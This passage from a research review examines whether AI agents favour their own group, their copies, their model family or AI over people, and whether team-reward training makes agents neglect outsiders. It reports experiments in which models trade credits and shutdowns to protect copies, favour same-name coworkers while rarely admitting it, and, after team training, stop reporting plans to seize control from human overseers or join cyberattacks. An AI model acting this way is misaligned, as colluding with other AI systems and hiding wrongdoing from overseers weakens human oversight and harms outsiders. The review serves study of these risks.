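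Self-categorization theory describes a subtler loyalty, in which a committed member adopts the group's norms, even a norm of generosity to outsiders. The logs can't rule this out, because no agent in the six sees only the other group's behaviour. That condition could distinguish an agent that follows its own group's norms from one that copies whatever behaviour it sees. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed preference for insiders than against identification with the group.

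The agents also did not seem loyal when their group was in trouble. Chen added a neutral third group and had one of the other groups exclude and rob the agent's own group. Agents could then give up three of their ten points to leave. All the agents on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra left, as did 30 to 72 per cent of those on several other models. Some of these models had never said they would leave when asked. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group. An attack from outside did not reliably increase favouritism either, which rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o but fell by 2 on GPT-5.1.

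Yet the same agents seldom accepted when Chen offered them a free move to a richer group. None accepted on eight of the fifteen models, and at most a tenth did on six more. Most explained that their own group had returned their support. That sounds more like the hope of getting something back, which Toshio Yamagishi uses to explain minimal group results, than like pride in the group. Copying can't easily explain the refusals, because the logs contained no examples of members turning down an offer.

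Chen's account failed one of its tests. It predicted that an agent that watched a fellow member win a prize and share it with the group would conclude that members are generous. On some models, the agent rewarded the winner but treated the rest of the group as before. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour, not from one act.

Bias can also grow out of experience, without loyalty or imitation. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, models assigned tasks to members of artificial demographic groups that did not differ. The models formed biases about the groups and assigned tasks less fairly than human participants did, and newer and larger models were worse. The paper links this to a known problem in which a decision-maker stops exploring too soon and judges a whole group by a few early results. For example, a scheduling agent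 might start avoiding clinic B's patients after two of them miss appointments.

### What to expect from a deployed agent

For clinic A's scheduling agent, loyalty and copying lead to different predictions in most situations:

| Situation | An agent loyal to clinic A | An agent that copies what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| It has no booking records yet | Favours A's patients | Favours them slightly, because of the label |
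| Records show each clinic favouring its own patients | Favours A's patients | Favours A's patients |
| Records show A's staff sharing slots fairly | Still favours A's patients | Shares fairly |
| Records show A's staff giving slots away to B | Still favours A's patients | Gives slots away to B |
| A's doctor has exaggerated urgency and B's has been honest | Tends to side with A's doctor | Sides with B's doctor, if the model is strong enough to track both |
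| Clinic B takes over the agent | Is slow to change sides | Changes sides quickly |

A copying agent and a loyal agent behave alike when the records are partisan. Many real organisations have such records, so watching an agent at work may not reveal which kind it is. The difference matters if someone wants to change the agent's behaviour. A copying agent may become fairer when it sees fairer records, but anyone who can edit the records can also turn it against either clinic. A loyal agent would be harder to manipulate this way and harder to correct.

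Chen's evidence from agents that changed groups favours copying. When these agents divided points between strangers, they followed their new label on 14 of 15 models, although agents on several models still rewarded old colleagues who had treated them well.

It is harder to predict how agents would treat the emergency patient who belongs to neither clinic. Everyone in these societies belonged to some group, so an agent always had a pattern to apply. The closest comparison is a newcomer without a record. When agents on 11 of the 15 models divided points between an established member and a newcomer, they gave the established member about 9 and the newcomer 1. Agents like these may treat someone with no history as badly as someone with the wrong label.

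### How a population takes sides

In the first round there is nothing to copy, so in the societies that built up their own histories, the earliest unequal splits must have come from the label or from chance. The label's small effect therefore still matters, because it can start a partisan record that later agents read and reinforce. Lee's simulations, in which a slight difference in compliments grew into a lasting difference in trust, are consistent with this. When the first moves are even, as with GPT-6 Astra, the record stays even.

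Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a mathematical model to ask when biased individuals produce a divided population. Their 100 simulated agents exchange yes-or-no opinions. An agent comes to trust those who agree with it, and moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts. Some agents are also biased by an arbitrary label:

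perceived agreement = real agreement + b for an insider, or − b for an outsider

Suppose b is 0.5 and an outsider says something the agent mildly agrees with, at a strength of 0.3. The agent perceives this as −0.2, which counts as disagreement, so its trust in the outsider falls when it should have risen.

These are simple programs, not language models, but Caticha and colleagues checked the programs' rules against a language model. Its opinion changed in the predicted direction in 95 per cent of measurements, and its trust did so in 86 per cent.

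Even without bias, the simulated population splits into two hostile camps, but these are unrelated to the group labels. If enough agents favour their own group strongly enough, the camps match the labels in both trust and opinion. If the bias is very strong, agents trust their own group and distrust the other regardless of anyone's opinions. If agents favour outsiders instead, they form conflicting loyalties and no stable camps. The result depends on how many agents are biased as well as how strongly, so testing one agent can reveal its bias but not whether a population of such agents would divide along group lines.

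## Do AI models favour their copies, their model family, or AI over people?

Unlike the Circles or Kappas, which an agent belongs to only because an experimenter gave it that label, some groups have a real connection to the agent: copies of itself running alongside it, other models from its developer, and AI systems in general. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found some favouritism towards each of these three groups. But a model may favour another because it expects something in return, because a name in the prompt suggests how it should behave, or because it prefers the way models write. Favouritism is good evidence of identification only if it persists without these causes.

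### What a model gives up for its copy

In Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy, a model chooses between packages of credits for itself and another model. They designed the economy to separate concern for the other model from the hope of getting something back. Each model pays 10 credits a round for upkeep, and the platform shuts down any model whose balance falls below zero. According to the prompt, a credit is worth about a dollar, and the model can spend it on whatever goals it prefers.

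To find out how much a model values another's credits, the experimenters offer it a choice between 40 credits for the other model and some number of credits for itself. They adjust that number until the model picks each package half the time:

exchange rate = credits for itself at that point ÷ 40

This is a welfare weight like the ones in the scanner example. A model that switches at 10 credits gives the other model a weight of 0.25, and one that switches at 40 gives it a weight of 1.

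Another choice determines whether the model making it survives. The chooser starts with 9 credits and owes an upkeep charge of 10. One package pays it 1 credit, which leaves it with zero, and it keeps running. The other package pays it nothing and gives the other model 10,000 credits, which leaves the chooser at −1 and shuts it down. In the reverse version, the other model has 9 credits, and the chooser can earn 100 credits by letting that model be shut down.

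None of these choices shows a model's motive by itself. A model might give credits away because it cares about the recipient, hopes for a favour later, or expects the recipient to spend them on goals they share. To separate these motives, Perrault and Wilder changed one feature of the situation at a time.

| What the experimenters change | What they hold constant | What it suggests if the model's choices change |
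|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners can see its choices | The description of the other model | Interest in reputation or a later favour |
| "Continuation" or "fork" | The other model's weights, history and ability to repay | Concern for one more than the other |
| The other model's goals, such as spending spare credits on video games | The credits on offer | Either motive |

Changing the other model's goals is more informative if the first model's choices stay the same than if they change. A model that gives credits away to advance its own goals should choose differently depending on what the recipient will spend them on.

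The experimenters also replaced credits with preferred work, which is harder to use for a further purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred labelling data to tutoring and would accept fewer credits to do it, so they let Sol take on some tutoring to give the other model more labelling. Both models earned the same number of credits either way. If Sol gives up work it prefers in a single encounter, it has less to gain from the recipient later.

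Sol had mixed motives. It valued another model's credits as highly as its own only if that model was its continuation, its fork, or one with similar goals. When its choices were public, it gave away more credits and more of its preferred tasks, so some of its generosity depended on reputation. Publicity did not make it more willing to be shut down for another model, or less willing to let another model be shut down.

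Sol gave up preferred tasks for its continuation about half the time, more often than for any other partner. It was also willing to be shut down for a continuation but not for a fork. A fork could repay Sol just as well as a continuation could, so Perrault and Wilder attribute the difference to concern for the continuation itself.

Yet Sol was also usually willing to let the continuation be shut down in exchange for 100 credits. That is odd for an altruist, but it makes sense if Sol wanted the largest combined balance and did not mind whether it or the continuation kept running.

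This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing identification, because Sol seemed to treat the continuation's interests as its own. But a fork is also a copy, so Sol was identifying with one future self rather than with its copies as a group. It may also have been following the ordinary meaning of the words, since a fork is something that has split off. Or it may simply have been prudent in planning for what it had been told was its own future.

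GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, behaved much like Sol. It was somewhat reluctant to let any other model be shut down, and making its choices public had little effect on this. But it gave unfamiliar models more credits and preferred tasks when its choices were public.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other model. It valued almost any other model's credits as highly as its own, let itself be shut down to keep others running, and refused to let them be shut down for its own gain. It also nearly always accepted less appealing work so that others could have better work. Whether its choices were public made little difference. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let be shut down. These results are the experiment's best evidence of concern for others without hope of a return, but they don't do much to show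 that Fable identified with a group, because it treated insiders and outsiders almost alike.

Models might also cooperate with their copies because copies are easy to predict. If two copies will make the same choice, each can help the other and count on getting help back. Perrault and Wilder tried to elicit this reasoning with the repeated evaluation that led Fable to favour its copies, but Sol and GLM kept more for themselves. Fable also became more willing to let a copy be shut down if that earned more credits, which suggests that it was trying to score well rather than protect its copies.

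The models' stated reasons would have revealed only part of this. GLM's full reasoning was available, and most of its response to publicity came in answers that mentioned reputation or a returned favour. Only summaries of Sol's reasoning were available, and several changes in its behaviour barely showed up in them. The setting was also plainly artificial. GLM mentioned a possible test or simulation in 19 per cent of its answers in the basic version, while Sol did so in 4 of 400 answers across all versions. Sol may still have recognised the test without mentioning it.

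### Helping models from the same family

Copies are the narrowest group an AI could belong to. A wider one is the model family, such as Claude or Gemini. In a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Cassel tested whether models in realistic working environments treat members of their own family better.

The study covers seven settings. In one, a model manages another agent whose code has received abusive comments, and may comfort it. In another, a model has filled a queue for shared computers, and may give up places so that a newcomer can get some work done. In a third, a user asks a model to design an experiment that might be bad for the AI it tests, such as one with an impossible task, and the model may object or add a way for that AI to leave.

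Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the helper's role. Opus 4.8 helped most often, in 38 per cent of cases, and the others helped in 27 to 32 per cent. Cassel calls this behaviour apparent "welfare regard", because it looks like concern for the other model's welfare but may have another cause.

Claude and Gemini helped models from their own families more than models from other families. Opus 4.8 helped in 48 per cent of cases when the other model was also a Claude, and in 36 per cent when it came from another family. Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families. Averaged across the settings, no model's gap exceeded 13 percentage points in either direction.

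The gap varied a lot between settings, which the averages don't show. Claude's gap appeared in five settings, but in one of them it did not appear again when Cassel repeated the test. It was close to zero when Claude managed another agent or saw a struggling peer on a message board, the two settings that produced most of Gemini's gap. If models had a general loyalty to their family, the gap should be more consistent across settings. Grok's results also count against the idea that models automatically side with their own kind.

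Cassel then tested whether Claude was responding to the other model's behaviour or to its name by giving some agents false labels in a setting where coworkers compete for resources. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but with a real Opus 4.8 in only 15 per cent when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The label clearly affected how often Claude shared, and the underlying model made no significant difference.

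So Claude was not recognising its relatives by how they wrote or acted. The name might have made Claude expect a more capable coworker, but Claude rated both models' ability at about 75 out of 100. It might instead have made Claude expect a more trustworthy one. Cassel points out that a model may have good reason to trust another that reasons as it does, which would justify some of the favouritism. Or Claude may have favoured the coworker because the name identified it as part of Claude's own group.

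Claude seldom cited the name. When it shared with a coworker labelled as Claude, it usually described this as maximising efficiency. When it kept the resources from a coworker with another label, it usually said that it needed to focus on its own task. Across all the settings, a review of 510 transcripts in which Claude dealt with another Claude found that it admitted being influenced by the other model's identity in about 10 per cent, denied it in about 3 per cent, and did not mention identity at all in 71 per cent. One of the more candid explanations was "We're both the same model doing legitimate independent work." (The reviewers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned identity more often.)

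The agent's assigned role mattered more than model family. In another coworker setting, Claude nearly always gave up capacity when the prompt made it responsible for how all the agents fared, and almost never did when it was responsible only for its own service. The other model's label made the most difference when the prompt hardly described Claude's role. A scheduling agent clearly instructed to put clinic A first might therefore treat clinic B's agent much the same whether or not it is another Claude. Vague instructions would leave more room for favouritism.

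Cassel cautions that the help might come from real concern, a general dislike of text that sounds distressed, a habit of being helpful, an assumption that the other model has the same goals, or a sense of collective identity. Unlike Perrault and Wilder's experiments, Cassel's did not vary whether the other model could return the favour. Claude's behaviour is what we would expect from a model that identifies weakly with its family, but trust in a familiar name would explain it about as well.

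### Teams that split by name

Model family names can also divide a team whose members share a goal. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight families into cooperative games. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the vote. In the other, they voted to remove members one at a time. Each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others in every round. The agents won or lost together, so none had anything to gain by supporting its own family.

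The researchers recorded which agents came to agree with each other, used an algorithm to find clusters, and scored how closely the clusters matched the family labels. A score near 0 means the clusters are unrelated to the labels, and a score of 1 means they match exactly.

| What agents could see | Electing a leader | Removing members |
|---|---|---|
| No family labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
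| True labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

When each agent was told that it belonged to a family other than its own, the team split according to the false labels, not the real families. With families of equal size, the clusters' match with the real families scored only 0.03 to 0.13. Colour labels also split the team. In the removal game with 12 agents, they produced scores of 0.67 to 0.75, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for family names.

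Del Giudice and colleagues also checked whether writing style played a part by measuring how predictable the other agents' messages were to each model. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, whatever the labels were. But the votes an agent was inclined to adopt followed the labels, so a model can be sensitive to its family's style without using it to choose its allies.

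These splits hurt the teams' performance. Teams with visible labels needed about 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, where each team submitted its elected leader's answer, teams with labels were also right about a tenth less often than teams without them.

Agents could show this apparent factional loyalty without caring about their family. Nothing distinguishes the candidates for leader, so agents need some way to settle on the same one, and a shared label is an obvious starting point. If each family starts by agreeing on its own candidate, the team then has to reconcile several blocs. Labels are even more useful in the removal game, which ends when the number of survivors is no larger than the smallest family, so agents can decide who stays by choosing one family.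 The agents' messages fit this explanation, since they contained more coordination language with false labels than with true ones.

An experimenter could test this by giving the agents another way to coordinate, such as a rule to choose the agent with the lowest number as leader. If the labels only helped agents to coordinate, the factions should then disappear. Agents that identified with their families would still have a reason to resist a leader from another family.

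### A taste for AI prose

The widest of these boundaries puts all AI systems on one side and people on the other. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour things that an AI has described. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, then had five models write descriptions of the same items. The same five models then read one human-written description and one by a model, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. The prompt did not reveal who had written each description.

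Thirteen research assistants also chose between many of the pairs, without knowing which texts were human. These are the shares that chose the description by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023:

| Description of | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The comparison with people matters because GPT-4 may have written better descriptions. Laurito and colleagues treat people's choices as a rough upper limit on how much better the descriptions were, and count any further preference by the models as bias. By this standard, the bias is large for products and smaller for papers and films. When the older GPT-3.5 described the films, people and models preferred its descriptions about equally often, so the bias disappeared. The human figures are uncertain because only six people judged each kind of text.

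Laurito and colleagues describe the result as possible discrimination against humans. They think AI prose may lead a model to judge whatever the prose describes more favourably, but they also suggest that models may be reacting to signs of class, race or nationality in human writing. In either case, a model could disadvantage people without any concept of "us" and "them".

A preference based on kinship should probably be strongest for a model's own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the same data. All five models both wrote descriptions and chose between them, so the results form a five-by-five grid for each kind of text, with each model's verdict on its own writing along the diagonal:

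own-model preference = average share on the diagonal − average share elsewhere

On products, for example, models chose AI-written descriptions 78.8 per cent of the time when the same model had written them and 77.5 per cent when another model had. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was only 1.9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The study would almost certainly have detected a real difference of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3. The two OpenAI models did not favour each other's writing either. However, every model favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them at least 77 per cent of the time.

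Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. But the calculation uses public data, and other research suggests the same conclusion. In one study that Żatuchin reviews, 20 models judged answers of equal quality; eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study found that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. AI prose tends to be predictable to models, so this could produce a general preference for it.

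Some results fit identification better. Żatuchin also cites two studies in which models scored answers from their own family roughly 3 to 12 points higher, even though no model judged its own answers. However, related models may share a style as well as a name. Experimenters can separate the effect of style from that of group membership by labelling human prose as AI-written and AI prose as human. A model that prefers the style of AI prose would still choose it under a human label, while a model that favours AI as a group would choose whatever is labelled AI-written.

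The difference matters for clinic A. Suppose its agent reads referral letters and decides which patients need the scanner most. If the agent prefers AI-written prose, it may favour a clinic B patient whose letter came from a chatbot over a clinic A patient whose doctor wrote the letter. Its bias would then work against the group it serves. Patients whose doctors don't use AI would lose out at both clinics, even if neither agent classed people as outsiders.

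### When the other group is human

Soffer and colleagues used labels to separate AI from people in their experiment on whether models follow a wrong majority. The nine tasks ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to answering difficult exam questions. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer for the majority's wrong one with these labels and with the other two kinds. Without labels, they did so 13.3 per cent of the time.

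| How the experimenters labelled the groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

Models followed an AI majority more often than an unlabelled one. They followed a human majority about as often as an unlabelled one, but gave less weight to majorities from other AI families or the other colour. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to take people's views seriously. Their simpler explanation is that models may assume unlabelled study participants are human, in which case a human label would add no information.

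The division between AI and people produces the smallest gap in the table, though it should produce the largest if models identified strongly with AI as a group. Division by a meaningless colour produces a gap more than twice as large. Perhaps a model knows nothing about "Group Green" except that its members are outsiders, but associates "human" with many reasons to listen. The results suggest that models respond to being told that there are two sides, and that what they know about people partly offsets this effect.

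Even a small gap could matter when a person disagrees with several agents. A human who gave the right answer made models more likely to side with a wrong AI majority, as did other dissenters from outside the group. A doctor who correctly objects to a decision by several scheduling agents could therefore make another agent more confident in the mistake. The difference between AI and human majorities was no longer significant when models reasoned before answering. The largest of the 12 models had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading systems.

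Following someone's answer is also different from caring what happens to them. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* comes closer to testing how much weight agents give to others' welfare. Its 64 agents, all running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, played the role of students at the same school and divided points between insiders and outsiders using matrices like Tajfel's. Each matrix had 13 columns. Column 1 was best for the insider, column 13 was best for the outsider, and column 7 treated them about equally. The matrices differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

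| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Average column, both groups AI | Average column, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both groups were made up of agents, the agents favoured their own group with every matrix, and most strongly when doing so harmed the outsider least. In the matrix with the smallest losses, column 3 gives the insider 11 points and takes 10 from the outsider, while column 7 takes 2 from each. When both recipients came from the same group, the agents treated them roughly equally.

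When the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human, their favouritism disappeared. Their choices moved close to the middle column and did not differ significantly from their choices between two members of the same group. If the agents simply identified with AI, their favouritism should have increased, since humans differ from them more than other agents do.

The paper's explanation is that models learn a bias between groups from human writing and separately learn a norm of treating people well, which restrains the bias only while the agent believes it is dealing with people. Alternatively, the word "human" may have made the agents more careful because it suggested that someone would judge them. It also changed the story, since the agents were already playing schoolchildren and now learned that only the other group was human. Results from one small model can't show which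 explanation is right.

Other evidence suggests that models do not generally favour AI over people when they share out resources. Cassel cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which agents played trust games, where one player sends money to another in the hope of getting some back. Most of the models sent less to AI partners than to human ones. The amounts may partly reflect how much the models expected to get back, not just concern for the partner, but a model that preferred AI would be expected to send more to AI partners.

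The habit of taking sides probably comes from human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had no post-training, and some of the post-trained models wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others. The base models had no copies or developer to favour, so they must have learned the pattern from the way people write about "us" and "them". A group label, such as the name Claude or a colour, may be enough to trigger it.

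## Could training an AI to serve its group make it neglect outsiders?

Base models learn to distinguish "us" from "them" from human writing, before they receive any rewards. Post-training then rewards the models for results, and some developers now reward a team of agents for what it achieves together. Such a reward doesn't measure effects on anyone outside the team, so an agent might learn to help its teammates while ignoring the harm that help does to other people.

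### What a team's reward leaves out

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. If the reward counts only the team's results, training does not favour a harmless action over one that harms outsiders but helps the team equally. If the harmful action helps the team slightly more, training favours it.

Suppose an action brings the agent's group 1 and costs outsiders 10. If the agent gives its group a weight of 1, then:

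value of acting = 1 − 10 × (weight on outsiders)

Suppose an action gains an agent's group 1 and costs outsiders 10. An agent that gives outsiders no weight values the action at 1 and takes it. At a weight of 0.1, it values the action at zero, and at any higher weight it refuses. A hostile agent would also take the action, but indifference is enough, and an indifferent agent would take it even if it cost outsiders 10,000. Even a small weight rules out the worst cases, since an agent with a weight of 0.01 refuses anything that costs outsiders more than 100 times what its group gains.

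A training method in *s³* (2026) shows how the outsiders drop out of the calculation. Eight teams of language-model agents attempt the same problem separately, and everything that a team's members write gets the same score:

score = (team's reward − average reward of the eight teams) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If four teams take the harmful action and earn 1 each, while the other four refuse and earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The calculation leaves out the outsiders' loss of 10, so the first four teams score +1 and the others −1, and training makes the harmful action more likely.

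This example assumes that harming outsiders raises the score during training. Many maths and coding tasks have no outsiders to harm, so the score doesn't directly reward or penalise concern for them. An agent that began with some concern might keep it. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks such as trading or negotiation, where a team can gain by making others worse off.

The argument also applies to an agent rewarded only for its own results. Such an agent has no more reason to consider outsiders than one rewarded for its team's results, and it has less reason to consider its teammates. A team reward would make things worse for outsiders only if working as a group weakened the agents' restraint or gave them more power to do harm.

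Developers can also put outsiders into the reward. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave game-playing agents a reward with three parts:

reward = self weight × own reward + team weight × team's average reward + system weight × everyone's average reward

The three weights add up to 1. With two teams of equal size and no self weight, an agent facing the choice above would refuse if the system weight were above about 0.18. This threshold is higher than 0.1 because "everyone" includes the agent's own team.

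Radke and colleagues found that a population could earn over 30 per cent more when its agents gave some weight to themselves or their teams than when they all worked for the whole population. The teams in these games were not in direct competition, so an agent could put its own team first without making another team worse off.

### Where concern for outsiders might come from

The main counterargument is that developers use more than team rewards and also train models to be honest, treat people fairly and avoid harm. In the example, any weight above 0.1 is enough. In Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy, Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost any other model's credits as highly as its own, which suggests that a model can come out of training with concern for a wide range of others.

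Training might also teach an agent to follow a rule against causing harm while still giving outsiders no weight. We can test for this by reversing the example, so that an action makes the group lose 1 and outsiders gain 10.

| Agent | Group gains 1, outsiders lose 10 | Group loses 1, outsiders gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on outsiders, no rule | Acts | Does nothing |
| No weight on outsiders, rule against harm | Refuses | Does nothing |
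| Weight of 0.2 on outsiders | Refuses | Acts |

A scheduling agent of the second kind would never cancel a clinic B patient's scan to free a slot for clinic A. But if it noticed that clinic B had sent a patient the wrong date, it wouldn't warn the patient, even though that would take only a moment. Tests that only check whether an agent refuses to do harm can't distinguish this agent from the third kind.

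### Learning to take sides from text

A model can learn hostility as well as neglect from text. After their sentence-completion test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several families of small models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats and tested them again.

| Source of the sentences | Increase in odds of a positive sentence, "We are" over "They are" | Increase in odds of a negative sentence, "They are" over "We are" |
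|---|---|---|
| Web pages written by people | 68% | 70% |
| Models before fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| Models after fine-tuning on partisan posts | 361% | 550% |

The models started out about as biased as the web. After training on partisan posts, they wrote fewer positive sentences about both "us" and "them", but the drop was smaller for "us", so the gap widened. The gap in negative sentences widened even more.

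Hu and colleagues then filtered the posts and fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 again. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", had little effect on the bias. Removing all the sentences of both kinds reduced it to roughly the original model's level or below, so the remaining partisan posts were apparently not enough to add to the model's bias. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its own documents could similarly check how those documents describe competitors.

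Some of the evidence supports the counterargument. Models tuned on people's preferences between answers tended to show less favouritism and hostility than the base models. Tuning models to follow instructions reduced hostility but had no clear effect on favouritism. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports that such tuning often narrowed the gap in how positively models wrote about the two groups, but gaps in toxic language were more persistent.

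However, this is weak evidence about how an agent will act. A model may learn to write politely about "them" without becoming more willing to give up something for them. Many of the tuned models also needed a different prompt from the base models, which makes the comparison less direct. The bias also persisted in logs of real conversations, where the odds of a negative sentence were 57 per cent higher when a model wrote about "them" and 158 per cent higher when a user did.

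### Teams in games

Researchers studied shared rewards in small game-playing agents before applying the method to language models. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that shared their rewards in proportions that changed from game to game. Each agent had only imprecise information about who was sharing with whom. Baker then tested the agents without reward sharing.

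In one game, three agents had only enough food for two and could attack one another. Agents trained without shared rewards died about equally often. After training with shared rewards, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in a game, because the other two had teamed up and mostly kept it away from the food. Even so, the agents as a group died less often and earned more on average.

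Baker's training never rewarded an agent for another's loss. Because there was too little food for everyone, two agents had enough reason to attack the third even if they were indifferent to it. Their alliance is also not clear evidence of loyalty, because during the test each agent was playing only for itself and could expect to gain from allying.

Baker also trained agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that shared rewards equally with their teammates and knew who those teammates were never learned to reciprocate, that is, to cooperate more with partners who cooperated than with those who didn't. Agents learned to reciprocate sooner when rewards were shared less equally and they were less sure how rewards were shared. An agent that always knows who its teammates are may get little practice in judging strangers by their behaviour.

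Agents can also shut out unfamiliar partners even when they value them as much as familiar ones. In self-play, an agent practises only with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on private conventions, such as using a particular harmless move as a signal to attack. A newcomer who doesn't know the signal will do badly with them.

### A language model trained for its team

The closest thing to a direct test in language models is *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, all with the same weights. During training, every copy gets the same credit for the company's result, regardless of what it contributed.

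The agents became more helpful to one another. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10 per cent of the team's attempts at a task early in training, and in almost 60 per cent near the end. Zarov and colleagues then tested ten saved versions of the model, from step 50 of training to step 200, in situations it had not trained on.

In one test, eight agents were split into two teams. Each agent divided its tokens between keeping them, helping its own team, acting against the other team, and contributing to a pool that benefited all eight. At step 50, agents spent 56 per cent of their tokens on acting against the other team. This fell to about 2 per cent by steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10 and 12 per cent by the end. The shared pool never received more than 1 per cent.

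The pool was already nearly empty at step 50, the earliest version tested, so there is no sign that further training on a team reward emptied it. This weakens the impression that the training turned hostility into indifference. The agents also came to keep about half of their tokens for themselves, so they weren't simply devoted to their own team.

They also became more cautious about relying on others. In another game, at least six of eight agents had to hunt a stag together to get the best result, while any agent that hunted a hare was sure of a smaller reward. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. Agents that chose the hare gave as their reason the risk that too few others would hunt the stag.

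Three further tests gave the agents a chance to do something harmful, and a way to tell someone outside the group about the problem.

| Scenario | Refused to do harm | Reported it at step 50 | Reported it at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control from a human committee | All agents | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Sign a false safety report | At least 99% of agents | 68% of agents | 53% of agents |
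| Join a cyberattack | All agents | 77% of runs | No runs |

The refusals support the counterargument, because 200 steps of training on a team reward did not remove the agents' restraint. The fall in reporting looks more like the behaviour of the agent that has a rule against harm but gives outsiders no weight. Zarov and colleagues call the problem insularity and suggest that it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting anything outside the group.

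But the pattern is weakest where outsiders have most at stake. The false safety report concerned a product that could catch fire in customers' homes, and reporting in that scenario fell to about 37 per cent midway through training, then largely recovered. The lasting declines came in the two scenarios where agents would have reported to their overseers. This suggests more clearly that agents grew reluctant to involve overseers than that they grew more neglectful of the public.

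The team reward may not have caused the decline. Zarov and colleagues did not train a matching model to do the same tasks alone. They also cite earlier work in which single agents, too, reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options.

Avalon-M1 also tests rewarding a model for its group's results, which is different from training it to see itself as a member. No published study appears to have trained a model to identify with a group and then measured how it treats outsiders. Hao and Ho's training changed what models meant by "I", and the models became more protective of whatever "I" referred to, but a model could protect itself without neglecting anyone else. Researchers could test the question directly by training three versions of one model on the same tasks. They would reward the first for its own results, reward the second for its team's results,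 and teach the third that it belongs to the team. They would then give each version the two choices in the earlier table.

### How closely training resembles evolution

Zarov and colleagues compare their model's shared weights to a gene pool, in which roles that succeed become more common. The evolutionary models of parochial altruism are a useful guide only if training on a team reward meets conditions similar to those the models assume.

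| Condition | Does training on a team reward meet it? |
|---|---|
| Groups compete as groups | Partly. In *s³*, teams compete for a higher score but never meet |
| Agents can tell who is an outsider | Often not in training, where a task may include only teammates, but easily in use, from names and labels |
| Successful strategies spread | Yes, through changes to the shared weights |
| Agents deal mostly with their own group | Yes |
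| Helping the group costs the helper | Not in reward, since every member gets the same score |

The last condition matters most for hostility. In Choi and Bowles's model, altruists can spread only if there is war, because helping leaves them worse off than the selfish members of their group. A shared reward removes that disadvantage, so helpfulness within the team can spread without conflict. Training with a shared reward is therefore closer to the models without war, in which agents neglect outsiders but don't sacrifice anything to hurt them.

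That could change if the teams could reach one another. Each team's score in *s³* depends on how the others do, so a team could gain by sabotaging a rival. In the earlier example, with four teams on 1 and four on 0, a successful team that cut another successful team's reward to 0 would raise its own score from 1 to about 1.29. Keeping the teams apart prevents such sabotage but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

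A shared task can also set teammates against each other. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a common training method that scores each of a model's responses against other responses to the same prompt. If the reward depends on the whole set of responses, the method can reward each one for beating the rest, even when they are meant to work as a team. The paper proposes counting each response's effect on the others' rewards. Whether agents learn teamwork or rivalry may therefore depend on a detail of the scoring.

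### The Hugging Face incident

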